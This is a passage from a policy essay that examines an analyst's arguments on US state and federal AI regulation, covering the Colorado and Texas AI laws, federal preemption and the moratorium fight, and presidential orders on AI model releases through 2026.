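They also left out the parts of the letter that favoured the law. The Hill reported that Polis appreciated the sponsors' interest in preventing discrimination. He signed in the hope that the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He wanted legislators to improve it before it took effect.

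Polis had another objection that Czerniawski and Burns could have used. He complained that anti-discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, but that this law regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. His description is doubtful for employment law, which has covered unintended disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the argument that existing law is enough, because existing hiring law already has the feature Polis disliked.

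### Texas: from the first draft to HB 149

In 2024, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione circulated the first draft of TRAIGA, which resembled the Colorado AI Act. Czerniawski was one of 24 people who signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The signatories predicted that compliance costs would drive investment out of Texas, that the draft's "limited open-source protections" would make the state unwelcoming to open-source AI, and that the burden would fall especially on small businesses.

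In their last prediction, the signatories ignored an important exemption. The draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* exempted companies that met the federal definition of a small business. Small companies might still have faced higher prices from larger suppliers, but the signatories wrote as if the act's duties would apply to those companies directly.

Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149 in March 2025. The new version removed many requirements on private developers and deployers, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). In his testimony on 26 March, Czerniawski thanked Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and for focusing on the government's own use of AI. He also cited Governor Youngkin's veto of Virginia's HB 2094. Youngkin had objected that the bill would place "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups".

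He still opposed the bill, and nearly all of his specific criticism concerned one section. As introduced, that section of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibited AI systems that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint. It also barred online services from using AI to block, demote or demonetise users because of their political speech. Czerniawski argued that the section expanded discrimination law by treating political viewpoint as a protected class. He also thought it was inconsistent with another section, under which disparate impact alone could not prove intent to discriminate. The section did expand discrimination law, but the inconsistency is hard to see because the general ban on viewpoint discrimination also required intent.

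His constitutional argument was stronger. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's decisions about which posts to carry and how to arrange them are protected expression. The Texas section would have limited those decisions. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also questioned in a separate opinion whether the protection is as strong when a platform leaves such decisions to an AI tool. Czerniawski did not address that question, although the Texas section was about moderation by AI.

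The House committee kept the section in April and added an exception for speech that violated a company's published terms of service, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The exception would have let platforms avoid most of the rule by rewriting their terms. The section was removed before Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025. In its place, the enacted *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights, and states that this prohibition creates no new rights. Since the First Amendment restrains governments rather than private companies, the new wording probably has little effect on how platforms moderate content.

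Legislators met both of his specific objections. They also dropped a provision he had not mentioned in his testimony, which gave people the right to appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights and to receive an explanation. Many groups had criticised the bill, so these changes do not show that Czerniawski was responsible for them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

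The Texas law would do little for the woman the hiring program rejected. It prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and the deduction for employment gaps involved no such intent. A private employer need not tell her about the program. She might not even be able to use the attorney general's complaint website, because it is open to "consumers" and the law's definition of that term excludes people acting in an employment context. Title VII would still protect her if she learned what had happened.

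### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's leaders moved towards some of Czerniawski's views in 2025. In May, Weiser asked for a one-year delay so that his office would not have to implement "a problematic law" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). Polis called a special session in August. In the Consumer Choice Center's *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules* (2025), Czerniawski called a proposed replacement "rushed and even more detrimental", though he did not say which provisions he meant. In its August letter, the coalition asked for a pause until August 2027. Legislators delayed the law's start only from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

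In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the act. It argued that parts of the act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado. The court suspended enforcement without ruling on the merits, because legislators were likely to replace the act, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

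Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It provides that the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, which is close to what the Consumer Choice Center requested in August 2025.

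But the new law is broader than the old one in some respects. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it covers simpler software as well as AI, removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, and applies wherever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision. Under SB 26-189, the Denver retailer must tell applicants that it uses the scoring program, explain the program's role to those it rejects, and give them a chance to correct their data and have a person reconsider the decision. If a rejected applicant proves discrimination under existing law, the retailer and the developer share liability according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. Goodwin expects this to push companies towards the testing that the law no longer requires.

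The resulting law relies on existing discrimination law, as Czerniawski favored, and requires the disclosure that his opponents thought necessary to make existing law usable. The available evidence doesn't show that he influenced it. A working group that Polis convened, with members from industry, consumer groups, hospitals and school districts, negotiated the bill over six months while the federal government and xAI pressured the state. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of the first, according to the Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

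SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI's case could delay it. The company can seek an injunction within 28 days of the attorney general's formal rulemaking, and enforcement remains on hold until the court decides, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

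## His argument for one federal standard in place of state laws

Czerniawski favours federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, mainly because AI laws differ between states. From January 2027, for example, a retailer that uses the same hiring program in Denver and Dallas will probably have to give rejected applicants an explanation in Colorado but not in Texas. He has asked Congress for some form of preemption since March 2025, but has said much less about what the federal standard should contain.

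### The patchwork argument

Czerniawski made this argument at greatest length in his Washington Examiner column of 4 July 2025. AI products cross state lines as easily as websites do, so a company that sells one nationally has to follow the law of every state. If those laws differ, each requires separate legal work, which costs a small firm about as much as a large one and so burdens small firms most. He also objected that California and New York can "export their onerous regulatory regimes to the rest of the country". He did not explain how, but presumably companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest law everywhere than to build a separate product for each state.

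A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose that meeting each differing state law costs $50,000 and that ten states have one, for a total of $500,000. A startup with $2 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.001 per cent. But the startup would bear this cost only if the laws covered it, and the California and New York laws on frontier models mostly do not. Those laws also hardly affect graphic design and food delivery apps, Czerniawski's own examples of vulnerable businesses, though state rules on hiring programs or chatbots could.

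Czerniawski also counts some of the cost twice. A company that follows California's rule everywhere does the legal work roughly once, so it largely avoids the expense of complying with fifty different rules. He would be right to count both problems where state laws conflict or require the same information in different forms.

How much one state's rule affects other states depends on what it regulates. A developer can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so a California rule about training affects users in Ohio. But a retailer can easily show a notice to applicants in Colorado and not in Texas. The argument is therefore stronger against rules on building models than against rules on using them, which are the kind Czerniawski prefers. In the column he asked Congress to preempt "state AI model regulations", which would fit this distinction, but he also listed bills on elections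 and discrimination among the threats, and those mostly concern uses.

He also claimed that "Big Tech stands to gain the most from the patchwork", but trade associations that represent large technology companies have joined him in supporting preemption. In January 2026, Czerniawski and more than 40 others signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily. The signatories included NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. Large companies might gain an advantage over small rivals from a patchwork and still prefer no state rules at all. Their support for preemption weakens his suggestion that its opponents were helping Big Tech, though it doesn't make preemption a bad idea.

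### What the bill counts measure

Czerniawski usually shows the size of the problem by counting bills. In the March 2025 Americans for Prosperity comment, he and Burns counted over 700 bills in Congress and the states combined in 2024, and over 800 in the states alone by mid-March 2025. They correctly predicted that the total for the year would pass 1,000, and the Consumer Choice Center put it at more than 1,100.

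Most bills fail, however, and companies have to comply only with those that pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, some of which only set up studies or governed the state's own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted 210 bills that year that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, of which about 20 passed. The counts use different definitions, so the proportions are rough, but the number of new laws that bound private companies was probably closer to 20 than to 1,100. Only California and New York had enacted laws specifically on frontier model safety by the end of the year.

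Czerniawski's worry about large states doesn't depend on the totals, because one important law in a large state can still matter more than a hundred minor ones. Companies also spend money tracking bills that fail. The Center added that nearly a quarter of the 2025 bills came from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois, which it described as having a history of aggressive technology regulation. Those four states have about the same share of the American population.

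### The internet as a precedent

Czerniawski and Burns contrasted state AI bills with the approach of the Clinton administration, which they said helped the internet grow in the 1990s by not interfering. This is partly accurate. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the administration asked the private sector to lead and warned governments against unnecessary restrictions.

But Congress also passed rules for the internet in those years. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and it overrode inconsistent state rules. It is probably a better precedent for a single national standard than anything the two cite, because it combined preemption with a federal duty. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), by contrast, protected websites from most liability for what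 their users posted. An AI policy that copied it would restrict the lawsuits that Czerniawski wants to rely on after harm occurs.

Their specific precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years, it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales in discriminatory ways, such as taxing a book bought online but not the same book in a shop. States could still apply ordinary sales taxes within existing constitutional limits, and the act did not affect their laws on fraud, privacy and product safety.

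This is much narrower than a ban on AI safety rules. A state that can't tax internet access can raise the money another way, but if it can't require a company to test or disclose a dangerous product, its residents may have no other protection. Opponents also have reason for caution because a "temporary" preemption of AI laws could last. Congress repeatedly extended the act's three-year ban and made it permanent in 2016, a decision Czerniawski and Burns praised.

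Congress did not preempt state laws on data breaches. California began requiring companies to notify people of breaches in 2003, and by 2018 every state had its own law. Companies complained about the differences, but the internet industry still grew enormously. The breach laws resemble each other, so this doesn't prove that fifty AI laws would be harmless.

### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

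Czerniawski's support for federal power depends a good deal on how the federal government uses it. When President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, Czerniawski called it the latest example of the administration's "hostility toward emerging technology", according to Americans for Prosperity. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report on the training, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results, but it did not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

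He objected to Biden's use of an executive order as well as to its content. In his 2024 newsletter for Americans for Prosperity, he called the order "an attempt to sidestep the role that Congress plays". Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which he wrongly treated as purely an emergency law. The Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers in peacetime. But requiring regular reports on the development of a new commercial technology extended that practice considerably, and it was reasonable to ask whether Congress had authorised the extension.

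His employer's sister foundation requested records on the government's legal reasoning and sued when it got no answer. When the foundation made the request, its analyst Thomas Kimbrell said that if anyone was to regulate AI, Congress should do it through legislation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The failed moratorium

Two months later, Czerniawski and Burns asked the White House to push for "a moratorium to establish a learning period on AI" for Congress and federal regulators. They did not say how long the period should last or which laws it should stop, and only their comparison with the Internet Tax Freedom Act shows that they meant to restrain the states.

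The House passed a much more definite version in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI. States could still have enforced laws that applied to AI and other products alike. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, the rationale was to keep rules consistent and give Congress time to write a national framework.

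In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. A contributor to The Hill argued that this would have the same effect. Cruz then negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. She withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Czerniawski called the removal "a mistake that will ultimately harm American consumers and businesses".

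In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties told Congress that the ban would undo reasonable efforts to prevent known harms. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues listed deepfakes and the exploitation of workers among the risks in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. Their co-author Robert Rodriguez sponsored the Colorado AI Act. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that autumn. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and that attempt failed too.

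Most of these critics reasoned that states were acting because Congress had not. Sanders and Schneier pointed out in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that Congress seemed unable to act. Preemption without a federal standard would then leave a gap wherever existing law falls short. It might also make a federal standard less likely, because companies that no longer faced state laws would have less reason to accept one. Czerniawski's answer is that existing law would still apply, which is a reasonable answer for libel but a poor one for frontier model safety. In the July column he asked for preemption and "clear national standards" together, but in the January 2026 letter he again supported preempting first.

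### Utah, Montana and the one-way rule

Czerniawski has praised Utah's AI learning laboratory and Montana's right-to-compute law, both products of the state experimentation that preemption would restrict. The House moratorium exempted laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, so Utah could have kept waiving rules and Montana could have kept limiting its own power to regulate. But Utah probably could not have enforced its requirement to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, nor Montana its requirement to write risk policies for critical infrastructure.

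His positions are therefore compatible if states may loosen rules for AI but not tighten them. A company that is excused from a safety rule in one state can sell its product in the others, so lax rules can spread harm across state lines just as strict rules can spread costs. This weakens a defense he could offer, that Utah's waivers affect only Utah while California's rules affect everyone. He seems to value Utah and Montana more for their light regulation than for their independence from Washington.

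### Trump's plan, order and framework

The administration pursued the same goal without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended policies on open-source models, data centres and exports, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. In the Consumer Choice Center's release *Trump AI plan unlocks consumer benefits for the next tech revolution*, Czerniawski called the plan "a bold vision". The release, apparently also quoting him, praised a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past work for "quashing legal theories" that might slow AI products. The commission enforces consumer protection law, a large part of the existing law he says is enough, and narrowing its legal theories weakens that law.

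Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force that would do nothing but challenge the states' AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Czerniawski welcomed the order but told the Consumer Choice Center that executive orders "cannot create the stable, long-term framework the country needs". He called the order "ultimately a bridge" and asked lawmakers to create that framework.

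Czerniawski was right about the limits of presidential power. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The courts may not help the administration much either. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state law's effect on producers elsewhere often doesn't make it unconstitutional, but Congress can override such a law.

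Czerniawski did not object to the broadband condition in Trump's order, which seems inconsistent with his criticism of Biden for sidestepping Congress. Biden had acted where Congress was silent, and if that sidestepped Congress, Trump's order did so more plainly. It put a condition on money that Congress had provided, only five months after the Senate had rejected a similar condition by 99 to 1.

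The White House's National AI Policy Framework of 20 March 2026 at least took the proper route, as recommendations to Congress. It proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. In the Consumer Choice Center release, Czerniawski wrote that the framework "strikes the right balance" and respects states' rights. Protecting developers from liability for misuse fits his view that the law should punish the person who causes the harm, but it shares that view's weakness when the person can't be found or can't pay.

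### The Great American AI Act and its successor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a detailed draft of the Great American AI Act. Czerniawski had praised Obernolte for leading the moratorium effort. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have imposed duties on frontier developers covering transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, and would have restricted state laws for three years.

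The preemption clause drew the most opposition. More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In a letter quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026), over 130 organisations asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In the text that Check My Ads published, they predicted that companies would claim almost any state AI law regulated "development". An attorney general with a small budget might then drop a winnable case. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but was harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

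The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their generally applicable laws and their rules for businesses that use AI.

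Czerniawski does not appear to have commented on the draft or the bill. The preemption clause is close to the ban on state "model regulations" that he asked for in 2025, and it covers the laws most likely to affect other states. But the federal duties include independent audits, one of the burdens SB 1047 would have imposed. A response from him would show how much regulation he would accept in exchange for a single national standard.

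Congress has not passed the bill, and the terms under discussion are moving away from what he wants. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. If federal law gave developers fifteen days to report an incident and New York gave them three, New York's deadline would still apply. That would preserve much of the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, is more hopeful from a libertarian point of view, because the president says he wants light-touch rules and could veto any bill.

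### Federal control over model releases

The administration itself began to intervene much more heavily in AI in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a "voluntary" review of frontier models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Within two weeks, the government had used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable and the related Mythos 5 until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

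Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered because it had not been published. Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion about the order in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Just Security pointed out that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress, which the order did not claim.

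Some free-market groups objected. The James Madison Institute, whose president had signed the January letter with Czerniawski, warned that an administration could use its power over releases to extract concessions from developers and restrict speech. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argued that licensing would protect established companies from new ones. These are Czerniawski's usual concerns, but he does not appear to have commented on the June measures.

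Czerniawski's objections to Biden's order apply with greater force to the Trump administration's actions. Both presidents stretched older national security laws to cover AI models without a new vote in Congress. Biden required reports, while Trump's officials got a product withdrawn. In 2024 Czerniawski complained that citizens "shouldn't have to guess" what their government was doing, and his employer's foundation sued for records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that a different group, Protect Democracy, sued for the unpublished review framework in September 2026.

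Czerniawski has asked Congress to legislate under both Biden and Trump, but he has been inconsistent about what a president may do before it acts. He condemned Biden's order partly for bypassing Congress, yet welcomed Trump's December order, which also bypassed it. The June measures also show a risk in his proposal. If Congress removes the states' power over frontier models without limiting the president's, companies will have one regulator instead of fifty, but that regulator may be neither light-touch nor predictable.
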